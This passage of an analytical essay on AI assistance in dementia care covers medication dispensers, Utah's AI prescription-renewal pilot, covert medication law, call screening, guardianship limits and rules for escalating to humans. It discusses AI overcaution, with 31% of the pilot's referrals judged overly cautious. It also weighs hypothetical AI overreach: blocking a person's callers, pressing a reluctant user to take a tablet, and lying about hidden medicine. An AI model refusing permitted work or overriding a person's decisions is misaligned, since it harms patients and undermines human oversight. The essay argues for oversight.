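All 35 pairs dispensed at least one dose, and the first attempt took an average of one minute and 41 seconds. There were two critical errors, which stopped the machine from dispensing at all or dispensing correctly, and 17 lesser ones. The average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 70.2 out of 100, just above the researchers' benchmark of 68.

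That average combines two rounds with quite different scores. The first 15 pairs gave the device 79.0, while the next round gave it 63.3, which is below the benchmark even though the paper describes both as above average. The lower score is puzzling because the later group made fewer errors and worked slightly faster. Basapur suggests that staff may have been more involved in the first round. If so, that is a bad sign for someone like Ruth, who would use the device at home without staff. Of the 34 pairs who answered, 20 thought they would need technical support to use the device.

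HiDO's chief executive and chief technology officer co-wrote the paper. The study supports only the conclusion that people with mild impairment can get a tablet out of this machine in a clinic, with a caregiver beside them.

### Trials of the dispenser

It is still unknown whether the dispenser improves adherence, meaning how reliably people take their medicines as prescribed. UC Davis' *Treatment Adherence clinical trials* lists a randomised trial that will enrol 120 people with dementia aged 65 and over. One group will use the dispenser, while the other keeps its usual pill bottles or blister packs. Researchers will follow both groups for 12 months, with adherence as the main outcome, and will also look at hospital visits, cognition, quality of life and caregiver burden. The listing describes the trial as not yet accepting patients, so it has no results.

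A separate trial of 50 people is recruiting. According to UC Davis' *Improve Medication Safety for People Living with Dementia*, each participant needs a study partner, such as a spouse or adult child, who agrees to receive alerts about missed doses. The trial excludes people who score below 15 on a common 30-point cognitive test, because they may be unable to use the device independently. Caregivers can watch recordings of each dose on a website.

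Ruth could probably join if her son agreed to be her partner. People with no relative or friend to ask can't join, so the trial won't test what happens when there is nobody to receive an alert. The larger trial also involves caregivers, who will complete surveys and assessments. A good result would support using the dispenser together with an attentive human, so vendors shouldn't present it as evidence for the dispenser alone.

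Measuring adherence is difficult too. According to a grant record on OpenGrants that appears to describe the larger trial, researchers plan to use the device's automatic logs for one group and self-reports for the other. If both groups actually take 80% of their doses but the people with pill bottles remember taking 90%, the dispenser will look worse than it is. It will look worse still if its logs miss tablets taken from a kitchen drawer, and better if they count tablets that people later spit out. Counting leftover tablets in both groups would be a fairer but still imperfect comparison.

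According to the same record, the dispenser cut hospital admissions by 80% in an earlier pilot. That would be an extraordinary effect for a pill dispenser, and a randomised trial is the right way to test it. Another HiDO trial was due to finish in May 2026, according to a registry copy on Syfrah, but no results appear to be public. In October 2026, UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) still described the device as under test.

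High adherence isn't always good for the person. If Ruth's tablet makes her dizzy, a machine that gets her to take every dose could contribute to a fall. To guard against this, the 50-person trial has a pharmacist review each participant's medicines first, and the prescriber must remove or justify any that look unsuitable. The same review would be sensible for anyone installing a dispenser at home.

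### From a reminder to step-by-step help

Someone who forgets a tablet needs less help than someone who can't find the bottle. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, to adjust its help to the person's needs, using three levels. It starts with a spoken reminder. If that isn't enough, it also turns its head and points at the bottle. At the highest level, it leads the person to the bottle and gives one instruction at a time, such as opening the cap or drinking some water. It waits for an answer after each step and repeats or rephrases the instruction if none comes.

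The study tested the robot with 12 healthy adults, nine of them aged 20 to 30, and nobody with dementia. Participants searched a cluttered laboratory for an empty pill bottle. The first time, they searched by themselves but could ask the robot for spoken hints. The second time, the robot led them to the bottle. Opening the cap counted as completing the task.

With the robot leading, participants found the bottle in 29.7 seconds on average, compared with 91.8 seconds without. They rated the workload 13.9 out of 100, down from 20.2, and gave the system 83 out of 100 for usability. They had already done the task once before the robot led them, which may explain part of the improvement, although the researchers moved the bottle in between. The buttons for talking to the robot confused people and would probably confuse Ruth more.

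The experiment didn't test the adaptive part, because the researchers fixed the amount of help in each round. Participants wore gaze-tracking glasses, which might one day let the robot detect confusion, but the robot didn't yet use the gaze data.

Gangaraju and colleagues borrow a good principle from occupational therapy, which is to give the least help that works. It also fits supported decision-making, because all three levels of help leave the person to open the bottle. But the robot needs to distinguish someone who can't find the tablet from someone who doesn't want it. Gangaraju and colleagues treat reluctance as an unusual case, and instruct the language model to keep users "engaged and motivated to complete the task". If Ruth is avoiding the tablet because of her dizziness, a robot that walks her to the bottle and repeats each step is pressing her to take it. The robot should ask whether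 she wants help before giving more.

### Machines that already adjust a dose

Some people with type 1 diabetes already let a machine change their insulin dose many times a day. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to replace it. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump that delivers it. American regulators approved the first one in 2016.

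One widely used algorithm, Control-IQ, predicts glucose half an hour ahead and adjusts the background flow of insulin accordingly. It stops the flow if the predicted level is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If the predicted level is above 180, it can also add a correction dose, at most once an hour. These calculations depend on personal settings that the wearer and a clinician agree beforehand. Engineers call such systems hybrid because the wearer still enters meals into the pump.

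Brown and colleagues tested this algorithm in a 2019 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, the automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%.

This is level 5 authority over a drug that can kill, and it works well, but the conditions are unusually favourable. The pump gets a measurement of the drug's effect every few minutes, so it can correct many of its own errors. If it loses the sensor signal, it can fall back on a preset dose. The wearer has usually chosen the system, feels its effects and can take it off.

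The same conditions don't hold for Ruth's blood pressure tablets. Even if she measured her blood pressure every morning, the reading wouldn't show that she had felt faint on the stairs the evening before. The software would be adjusting her dose with very little information about how the last change had affected her, so it should only suggest that she talk to the prescriber.

Memory loss can also weaken the case for automated insulin delivery. Someone who forgets entering lunch might enter it again, and the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered. The clinician who authorised the system would need to review it as the wearer's memory declined.

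### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic automate routine prescription renewals. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment. The list of permitted drugs has 191 entries, including psychiatric medicines, but the company left out injectable drugs.

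Seven months in, Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah was still in its first phase, in which a doctor has to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of the AI's decisions in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The pilot currently runs at level 3, with a doctor as approver, and the later phases would move it to level 5.

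The company's own doctors supplied the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The 91% figure is more informative because the second review could only add approvals.

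In the other 28% of cases, the AI declined to renew and passed the request to a doctor. Reviewers judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more, which would save some patients a delay. But a needless referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a needless renewal might leave Ruth dizzy for another three months, so the company should be slow to risk more needless renewals for the sake of fewer referrals.

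Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* quotes the board's argument that each refill needs a clinical reassessment to adjust doses and look for side effects or interactions. Renewals should work this way, but busy clinics may not always manage it, so the board may be comparing the AI with an ideal doctor.

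The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the board report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. An independent evaluation has begun, and the pilot has dropped one drug from its list. About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, although an outside security test had found exploitable weaknesses. The state acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefits.

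Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments, for refills and for pelvic floor care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review.

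Agreement between doctors and the AI wouldn't reassure Ruth much, because both rely on the same answers. If she doesn't mention her dizziness, or her son answers the questions for her from another city, the doctor and the software could agree on a renewal that is wrong for her. For a patient with memory problems, a renewal should include a conversation with someone who has seen them recently. Until there is evidence about patients like Ruth, a prescriber should keep approving each renewal.

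### Giving medicine to someone who refuses it

An adult who can make the decision may refuse medicine, even if the refusal is unwise. The law makes some exceptions, for example for psychiatric treatment of people detained in hospital, but none of them allows a dispenser or a worried son to force a tablet on Ruth. If she lacks capacity, the rules depend on where she lives and sometimes on the drug.

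Massachusetts has an especially strong rule for antipsychotics. In 1975, patients at Boston State Hospital sued because staff were giving them these drugs against their will. In 1983, the state's highest court held in the case, known as Rogers, that even people committed to a psychiatric hospital keep the right to refuse them until a judge finds them incompetent. The judge must then apply substituted judgment, the standard the court had used for Saikewicz.

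The judge considers the patient's stated preferences and religious beliefs, the effect on the family, the likely side effects, and the outlook with and without treatment. If the judge concludes that the patient would refuse, doctors can't give the drug just because they think it would help. The court allowed narrow exceptions for emergencies, such as when the drug is needed to prevent immediate and irreversible deterioration of a serious mental illness.

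The rule matters in dementia care because doctors sometimes prescribe antipsychotics for agitation, although American regulators warn that these drugs raise the risk of death in older people with dementia. Massachusetts sensibly requires a judge's decision even if an incompetent patient accepts the tablets.

If Ruth lived there and a judge had found her incompetent, neither her son's tap on "approve" nor an AI's prediction of what she would want could authorise an antipsychotic. The dispenser should store the drug name, dose and end date from the court's order, and a fixed permission check like the one in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* could block anything the order doesn't cover.

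Rogers doesn't require a hearing for a blood pressure tablet. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act applies the same best-interests standard to both kinds of drug, outside the separate rules for detained patients. If Ruth lacked capacity and resisted a tablet, anyone who restrained her would have to reasonably believe it necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint would also have to be proportionate to how likely and serious that harm was, so one late blood pressure tablet would hardly justify holding her down.

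### Hiding medicine in food

Covert medication means giving someone a drug without their knowledge, often in food or drink. In England, staff may not do this to a person who has the capacity to decide about the drug. If the person lacks capacity and keeps refusing a medicine they need, hiding it may be lawful as a last resort.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence set out a procedure in its 2014 guideline for care homes. Staff first assess whether the person can make the decision. They then hold a best-interests meeting with the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the person's views. If they agree to go ahead, they record their reasons and a plan for giving the drug, which they review regularly. The pharmacist attends partly because crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver a whole day's dose at once.

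In 2016, a judge in the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity, considered the covert medication of a woman with dementia in a care home. The judge treated it as a serious interference with her private life and held that a change of drug or treatment should trigger a new review. If the family or professionals disagree about whether to hide a medicine, they can ask the court to decide.

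These safeguards would be easy to bypass in a private home. Ruth's son might ask the assistant which of her tablets he can crush into jam, and a helpful chatbot might tell him. The assistant should instead direct him to the prescriber and pharmacist, and shouldn't add the mixture to a carer's task list on his instructions alone. It should also refuse to tell Ruth that her blood pressure tablet is a vitamin, because that is another way of hiding a drug.

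A lawful plan would still create a problem for a voice assistant. Ruth might ask it whether there is anything in her yoghurt. If it lied, she would have good reason to distrust everything else it told her about her tablets, and if it told the truth, the plan would probably fail. The carers should therefore keep the plan in their own records, which the assistant cannot access, and answer Ruth's question themselves.

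## Managing contacts

Ruth's call screener makes decisions about callers, who have interests of their own. If it sends a friend to voicemail every afternoon, the friend loses those conversations too and may conclude that Ruth no longer wants to talk.

### From placing a call to ending a friendship

When Ruth says "Ring Joan", the assistant places the call at level 3, and her request counts as the approval. Suggesting that she ring Joan is level 2. The robot ElliQ also suggests calls and offers to set them up, according to Berlinger and colleagues. Such suggestions could do Ruth a lot of good, but if her son entered the contacts, the suggestions may all be to call family.

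Labelling a caller as suspicious is level 1 as long as only Ruth hears the label, but it is still a judgment about someone who can't reply to it. A warning of "suspected scam" may put her off a man from her church for good, so the system should give the reason for any warning, such as the fact that the number isn't in her contacts.

The screener delays a call by asking for the caller's name or taking a message. This is level 4 if Ruth knows a call is waiting and can pick up. Blocking goes further because it stops every later call from that number. It is level 3 if she agrees first, and level 5 if she has given standing permission. Telling a relative who the caller was is a separate act that reveals something about Ruth and the caller, even if the call goes through.

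Blocking a number, deleting a contact or leaving a few messages unanswered can end a relationship, and software should never have the authority to end one. Ruth can end a friendship herself, and the assistant can block the number at level 3 if she asks. She may only be angry after a quarrel, as in Kohn's example, so the assistant should check a week later whether she still wants the block.

### Why a blocked call is harder to notice than a missed tablet

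A blocked call leaves no trace in Ruth's flat, whereas a missed tablet usually stays in the tray, where a nurse or pharmacist can find it. If the system blocks her friends' calls, her phone is quiet, as it would be if they were on holiday. Her son gets through every Sunday, so he has no reason to suspect that others can't.

Medication also has a prescriber, usually from outside the family, but nobody has that job for friendships. Whoever sets the filter may therefore decide alone, and may be the person doing harm. A relative who was taking Ruth's money would have a good reason to block the neighbour who keeps asking about it. The screener would carry out the block like any other instruction and put the relative's own calls straight through.

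### What fraud costs and what a screener can catch

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. These figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, as reported in Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). About 6,800 people, 6% of the victims, lost $100,000 or more. They accounted for 70% of the money, an average of roughly $300,000 each.

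Many victims never report a fraud. The FTC estimates that fraud, including unreported cases, cost older adults between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, and acknowledges that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood" (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). The FBI received reports of more than $7.7 billion in losses among older adults that year (Bîzgă, 2026, *Older adults lost billions to scammers last year, FBI warns*).

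Old age alone is a poor reason to screen someone's calls. In FTC data for 2023, people over 60 were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, although they often lost more when they did. People aged 80 and over reported a median loss of $1,450. The figures are grouped by people's age, not how well they remember, so they don't show how much risk Ruth faces.

A call screener would also miss many of the most expensive frauds. Investment scams took $1.06 billion from older Americans in 2025, often after contact on social media (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). A screener on Ruth's phone wouldn't detect that contact. The FTC (2025) lists romance scams among the frauds that often cause losses above $100,000. These are even harder to filter because Ruth may have saved the fraudster's number under a first name by the time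 he or she calls.

A call screener that blocks reported numbers will miss fraudsters who keep changing theirs. If it admits only saved contacts, it will stop nearly every unknown caller, including a hospital that withholds its number. Software that listens to conversations might catch a request for money as it happens, but Ruth would have to let it hear her calls.

The loss figures measure neither how much fraud is prevented by screening nor how often screening stops genuine callers. If a vendor advertised only the share of fraudulent calls its screener catches, Ruth would also need to know the share of genuine calls it stops. Suppose she gets 1,000 calls, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the screener stops 90% of the fraudulent calls (45) and 4% of the genuine ones (38). Almost half of the calls it stops would then be genuine. Most of those would come from people who aren't yet in her contacts,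 which would make it harder for her to make new friends.

### Isolation and the guardians who cause it

Losing touch with people is harmful too. The American Bar Association's *Guardianship and the Right to Visitation, Communication, and Interaction* (2018) cites research linking isolation to depression, cognitive decline, dementia and early death. Some of the link with dementia may arise because people often withdraw as their memory fails, but that doesn't justify cutting them off further.

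Guardians sometimes cause the isolation. The adult children of the broadcaster Casey Kasem and the actor Peter Falk went to court to see their fathers over a guardian's objections, and then campaigned for new laws. The American Bar Association says the number of similar cases is unknown but "anecdotally frequent". That is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but people who have been cut off have difficulty reporting it.

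Ruth's son is likely to set the filter too strictly, because he will hear about fraud but not about friends who couldn't get through. A strict filter might not protect her money either, because if she talks to fewer people, fewer will hear about it when somebody asks her for money.

### Who may lawfully stop contact

In England and Wales, section 17 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets the Court of Protection decide what contact someone who lacks capacity has with particular people, and prohibit a named person from contacting them. Section 20 prevents the court from giving a deputy the power to impose such a ban. An attorney Ruth chose herself might have more say, depending on the document she signed, but only over decisions she can't make.

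Hilder (2026) held in *XY, Re* that a welfare deputy has only the powers that the court's order expressly gives. XY, a 29-year-old man with autism and a mild or borderline learning disability, had given strangers online his full name and address. His parents and two brothers were his deputies and could decide whether he took part in "particular leisure or social activities". They argued that this power covered his internet and social media use, and that they could make any welfare decision that neither the order nor the Act excluded. Hilder rejected both arguments.

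The judge also refused to add the power, although the family had waited a long time for the restrictions they wanted. By then the family, the health service and the council had agreed on a plan for managing XY's internet use, and Hilder thought it more likely to succeed because they had worked it out together. The delay is a drawback of this approach, especially if a fraudster is already calling. A short hold on a call would deal with that danger better than a lasting power to block anyone.

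American guardians traditionally controlled whom a person could see. The uniform guardianship act of 2017, a model for state laws, limits that power. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2024) reprints it with the official comments. Under section 315, a guardian may not restrict an adult's visits, phone calls, mail, social media or social activities unless one of three conditions applies:

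- A court has authorised the restriction in a specific order.
- A protective order, or a protective arrangement that a court has made instead of guardianship, already limits contact with that person.
- The guardian has good cause to believe the restriction is necessary because contact with a specified person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The restriction may then last no more than seven business days if that person is family or has a pre-existing social relationship with the adult, and no more than 60 days otherwise.

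The guardian has to ask the court for anything longer. The official comments add that an order granting "all powers available under state law" would not be specific enough. They also assign the right to contact to the adult rather than the visitor, because a visitor's right to see Ruth would limit her own choice of company. That seems correct, though a friend still has an interest in learning that the screener, not Ruth, refused the call.

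States have adapted the model in different ways. New Mexico kept both time limits, while Maine deleted them in 2019. In Maine, a guardian who restricts contact without a court order must immediately tell the adult, orally and in writing, and explain the right to object, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Virginia's training for guardians, *Restricting Contact with Another Person* (2025), requires any restriction to be specific and as mild as possible. Guardians can limit the time or method of contact, or require supervised visits, instead of ending contact. South Carolina is less protective because its courts can let a guardian refuse visits without first finding that the visits would do harm.

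### What a block setting should require

A product shouldn't give Ruth's son more control in practice than a deputy has, because he has no legal role and so has less authority. If a deputy can't ban Ruth's friend, her son shouldn't be able to do it quietly from a settings page. This is an argument by analogy, since these laws concern people with formal power over an adult and weren't written for call screeners.

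If Ruth couldn't decide for herself about contact with a particular caller, English law might still allow a short restriction that the people around her had discussed, even if none of them had been formally appointed to act for her. That is very different from one relative permanently blocking the number without telling her.

Any block against Ruth's wishes should therefore name one caller, record who ordered it and on what legal basis, and end on a fixed date. Where a representative has the power to restrict contact, the model act's limits of seven business days and 60 days would be sensible maximums, but automatic renewal would defeat their purpose. The screener should tell Ruth about the block aloud and in writing, as a guardian in Maine must, and remind her while it lasts because she may forget.

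Blocked callers also need an explanation. A recording could tell them that a screener stopped the call and let them leave a message for Ruth. Otherwise a friend may hear only an engaged tone and give up.

Blocks that Ruth has chosen can last longer, because they don't override her. She still needs a list of them that she can check and change without her son's password.

### Ruth's new acquaintance

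At level 0, the system lists a new acquaintance's calls to the woman it assists. At level 1, it tells her when he calls and might add that he has called nine times since Monday. At level 2, it could suggest that she let him leave a message, or that she talk to a friend before sending anyone money. At level 3, it could block him if she agrees. At level 4, it could take a message while she naps, unless she picks up.

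At level 5, the system could block the caller only if the woman had already given it permission to block such calls, for example those from numbers on a list of known fraudsters. Nine calls in a week wouldn't be enough, since a lonely man from her church might call just as often.

The system could listen in to find out whether he has asked for money, but that would intrude on him as well as Ruth. Asking Ruth after the call whether he mentioned money would be less intrusive. She may not remember, but she is more likely to remember then than on Sunday, when her son rings.

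The possible responses differ in what they do to the caller and in how easily anyone can reverse them:

| Response | Level and approver | What happens to the caller | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn Ruth | 1; Ruth, at set-up | He gets through if she answers | She can ignore the warning, though it may leave a bad impression |
| Hold one call | 4; Ruth, by silence | He leaves a message | She rings him back |
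| Tell her son | 3; Ruth | He may never know that her son has heard about him | Nobody can take the information back |
| Block him for good | 3; Ruth | All his later calls fail | Someone has to lift the block, and he has to try again |

A hold is the best first response to a doubtful call because it ends by itself and Ruth can hear the caller's message. If he asks for money, she can play the message to someone she trusts.

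If Ruth can decide about this friendship and wants the calls, they should continue even if her son is right about the man. If she can't decide, any restriction would have to be considered by a human with the legal right to impose one, and in England and Wales a deputy would have to leave a ban to the court. A guardian under the model act would also have to decide whether a man she met recently has a "pre-existing social relationship" with her. It would be safer to assume he does and apply the seven-day limit, since she could lose a friend if the guardian got this wrong.

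Protecting her savings may not require restricting her calls. If her bank offers it, Ruth could arrange a delay on unusually large payments. The delay would also help if a fraudster reached her by letter or social media, and she could keep talking to the acquaintance.

### Telling her son who has called

Ruth's call list could show that she has rung a solicitor, a helpline or a man her son dislikes. Her agreement to call screening doesn't give her son permission to see the list, so the system needs her separate consent to share it. At level 3, it asks each time, "Shall I tell your son about this call?" She might instead give a narrow standing permission, such as "Tell him if anyone asks me for money", which would be level 5. The system should then tell her each time it has used that permission.

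ElliQ's code of ethics promises to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission". Berlinger and colleagues report that the robot's developers arrived at a principle of user control by discussing whether a caregiver who had paid for it should have a claim on the data. That principle is right for Ruth's screener too, because even if her son bought the device, that doesn't entitle him to a list of her friends.

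Even relatives of people under guardianship don't automatically get that much information. According to the American Bar Association, the uniform act by default entitles a spouse and adult children to notice of key events, such as a move to a new main home, a significant change in the adult's condition or a death. Ruth has no guardian, so her son has an even weaker claim to know whom she talks to.

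She may also prefer to tell someone else, such as a friend from church, who might already know the acquaintance and wouldn't be tempted to bring up moving out. If she does want her son to know, the assistant can offer to ring him so that she can explain it herself. He can then ask her what the man is like, which he couldn't learn from a list of numbers. If she says no, telling him would override her decision, which nine phone calls wouldn't justify.

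Withholding information can isolate Ruth as well. The American Bar Association warns that a guardian can effectively stop visits by not telling friends that the person has moved or gone into hospital. Ruth could choose now which friends should hear if she leaves home for a while, so that Joan doesn't keep ringing an empty flat.

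## When the system must call a human

Ruth's system needs a rule for when to stop and hand a decision to a human. It could weigh the likely consequences each time, or follow a fixed list of decisions that always go to a human, regardless of the software's confidence level. Weighing consequences suits minor decisions whose risks somebody has measured, but the most serious decisions belong on a list.

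### EthEl and the late medicine

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed EthEl, an "ethical eldercare" robot that reminds people to take their medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that they haven't. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version that runs on the humanoid robot Nao and can walk up to a patient with the medicine and email the overseer if necessary.

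EthEl balances three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. This approach comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. Ross left the weighing to people's judgment, but a robot needs a more exact method. The Andersons therefore give each action a score for each duty, positive if the action fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it.

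A learning program then searches for a principle that fits ethicists' verdicts on example cases. It starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other, then tightens it until it produces all the ethicists' verdicts and none of their opposites. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of the project, reports that the scores allowed 18 possible cases and the program learned from four on which the experts agreed. The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a large benefit. In the 2010 version, the Andersons assumed a competent adult patient and left out the autonomy condition. That omission matters a lot for Ruth, who can still make many of these decisions herself.

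In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim work through Anderson and Anderson's case of a medicine that would make a patient slightly more comfortable if taken at a set time, when the patient doesn't want it. The system can notify the overseer or not, and neither option causes harm. Notifying secures the small benefit but violates the patient's autonomy, while not notifying respects the patient's autonomy but loses the benefit. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives a second case, in which going without the medicine does harm. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The second case leaves out benefit, so its benefit score is zero.

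| Case | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit at stake | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 2, −4) | Don't notify |
| Harm at stake | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |

Adding the scores would favour silence in the first case, by 1 to −1, but produce a tie in the second. The Andersons instead set thresholds for the differences between scores, because they found that fixed weights couldn't capture how the duties interact. Notifying is the better choice if it does better by at least one point on harm or at least three on benefit. It is also the better choice if it scores no more than one point lower on autonomy and isn't much worse on the other duties.

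The first case meets none of these conditions. The later version uses a narrower scale for autonomy, which would halve the penalty for notifying from 4 to 2, but that is still too high. In the second case, the difference in harm is enough by itself, and the patient's objection can't change the result.

The scores change the longer a dose is delayed. The overseer enters the greatest harm that missing the medicine could do and how many hours that would take, and does the same for the benefit. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* illustrates this with a patient named Edith. An hour after her dose was due, waiting is still safe, so reminding her scores (0, 0, −1) and leaving her alone scores (0, 0, 2). Once the delay becomes a considerable threat, reminding her scores (1, 1, −1), and later (2, 2, −1). The autonomy score for reminding her stays at −1 while the other two rise, until EthEl reminds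 her. If she keeps refusing, EthEl uses a similar calculation to determine when to notify the overseer.

This lets a doctor allow a day's delay for one drug and only a few hours for another. But the scores rise at the same rate whether Ruth forgot her tablet or skipped it because it makes her dizzy. The later version's harm scale also runs only from −1 to 1, so a designer could easily give a headache and a seizure the same score.

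### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' verdicts are a sound basis for such a principle. Irrelevant details can sway anyone's moral intuitions, and they think professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite looked at whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs and did not test their intuitions.

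In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested how often ethicists agreed with their program. They gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminders, and the ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five had worked on the project and matched the program every time, while the other four matched it 85% of the time. The test was also fairly easy, since 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from.

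The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, the question EthEl's original principle was meant to answer. The Andersons think machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree. By that standard, EthEl should be slow to challenge a refusal. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine can't always avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. They are right, so designers have to choose beforehand what the system does while it waits for a human.

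Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a quantity to trade. They imagine a company that could please its shareholders by giving false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the manager's autonomy must be worth more than 10,000 points to prevent this, but with one shareholder, two points are enough. Yet the company wrongs the manager equally in both cases. This argument works best against a system that adds up its scores, which EthEl doesn't do. But EthEl's thresholds have a similar fault, because one point of harm outweighs any loss of autonomy.

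On one account, an action violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with that person's plan of action. Suppose Ruth steps in front of a car because she believes the road is clear. Pulling her back doesn't violate her autonomy, because she never planned to walk in front of a car. By the same reasoning, if she refuses a tablet because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, the assistant can correct her.

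Hooker and Kim conclude that notifying an overseer doesn't in itself violate a patient's autonomy. The patient may prefer that nobody knows, but Hooker and Kim don't count a preference as a plan. Notification could violate autonomy if it made the patient lose a privilege they planned to use, unless they had given informed consent, which requires a proper conversation and a realistic alternative to agreeing.

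Requiring consent is sensible, but the rest of the account doesn't protect Ruth enough. She may plan to sort out her dizziness with the pharmacist before her son hears about it, and a message to him would ruin that plan. He might also start talking about a care home. The system can't reliably predict his reaction, so it can't assume that telling him is harmless.

### The expected-cost rule

Research on AI agents often uses simpler arithmetic. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a human. If it acts, the expected cost is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of the mistake. If it asks, the cost is the human's time and effort. The agent should therefore escalate when

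chance of error × harm of error > cost of escalating.

The agent should act alone only if its confidence is at least 1 minus the ratio of the harm of asking a human to the harm of an error. If an error is 20 times as harmful as asking, the agent needs to be at least 95% sure.

In Ruth's home, the system should also count her lost privacy and any loss of control over her own affairs among the harms of escalating. Suppose she takes a second tablet each morning, for epilepsy. At nine o'clock both tablets are still in the tray, and she can't remember whether she has taken any from the old box in the drawer. As before, suppose 40 of every 64 doses listed as untaken really were missed, so the chance of a missed dose is 62.5%.

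The system can leave the matter until the evening or ring the pharmacist. Let the call cost 5 points, of which 1 is for the pharmacist's time and 4 are for the intrusion on Ruth. These numbers are invented:

| | Blood pressure tablet | Epilepsy tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she missed it | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Harm if she missed it and nobody acts | 4 | 200 |
| Expected harm of waiting | 2.5 | 125 |
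| Cost of calling | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Wait | Call |

The burden of a call about Ruth's blood pressure tablet outweighs the harm of a missed dose, even if she has certainly missed it. For the epilepsy tablet, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a missed dose is above 2.5%, so the system should ring even if it estimates a 97% chance that she has taken it.

The human may also get it wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, adds the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. If the pharmacist gives the right advice 95% of the time, calling about the epilepsy tablet has an expected loss of 5 points for the call plus 5% of 200 for wrong advice. The total is 15, far below the 125 for waiting. If Ruth's son has no list of her medicines and is right only 40% of the time, calling him has an expected loss of 5 plus 60% of 200,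 or 125, which is no better than waiting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI agents that can pass tasks to a senior agent, under which they should escalate more readily when the senior agent is reliable, errors are serious and the penalty for escalating is small.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that handing a decision to a human is most useful before an irreversible step. For example, the system should call the pharmacist before anyone unlocks a replacement tablet, because the pharmacist can't undo a double dose.

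### When nobody knows the chance of error

The expected-harm rule depends on a probability that may be unknown. Suppose Ruth says she took her epilepsy tablet from the old box, and the system estimates a 1% chance that she is mistaken. The expected harm of believing her is 2 points, so the system doesn't call a human. If the true chance is 5%, the expected harm is 10 points and it should have called.

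Somebody would have to check about 200 such answers to reliably tell 1% from 5%. Even if Ruth gave one every morning, collecting them would take more than six months, and her memory might change by then. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a systematic bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it further. The system can't correct for this bias without an estimate of it.

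The estimates are even weaker for contacts. National fraud figures don't give the chance that Ruth's new acquaintance is after her savings, and nobody knows how many points a lost friendship is worth. If the designer assumed the worst whenever the chance was unknown, the system would call somebody about almost everything new in Ruth's life.

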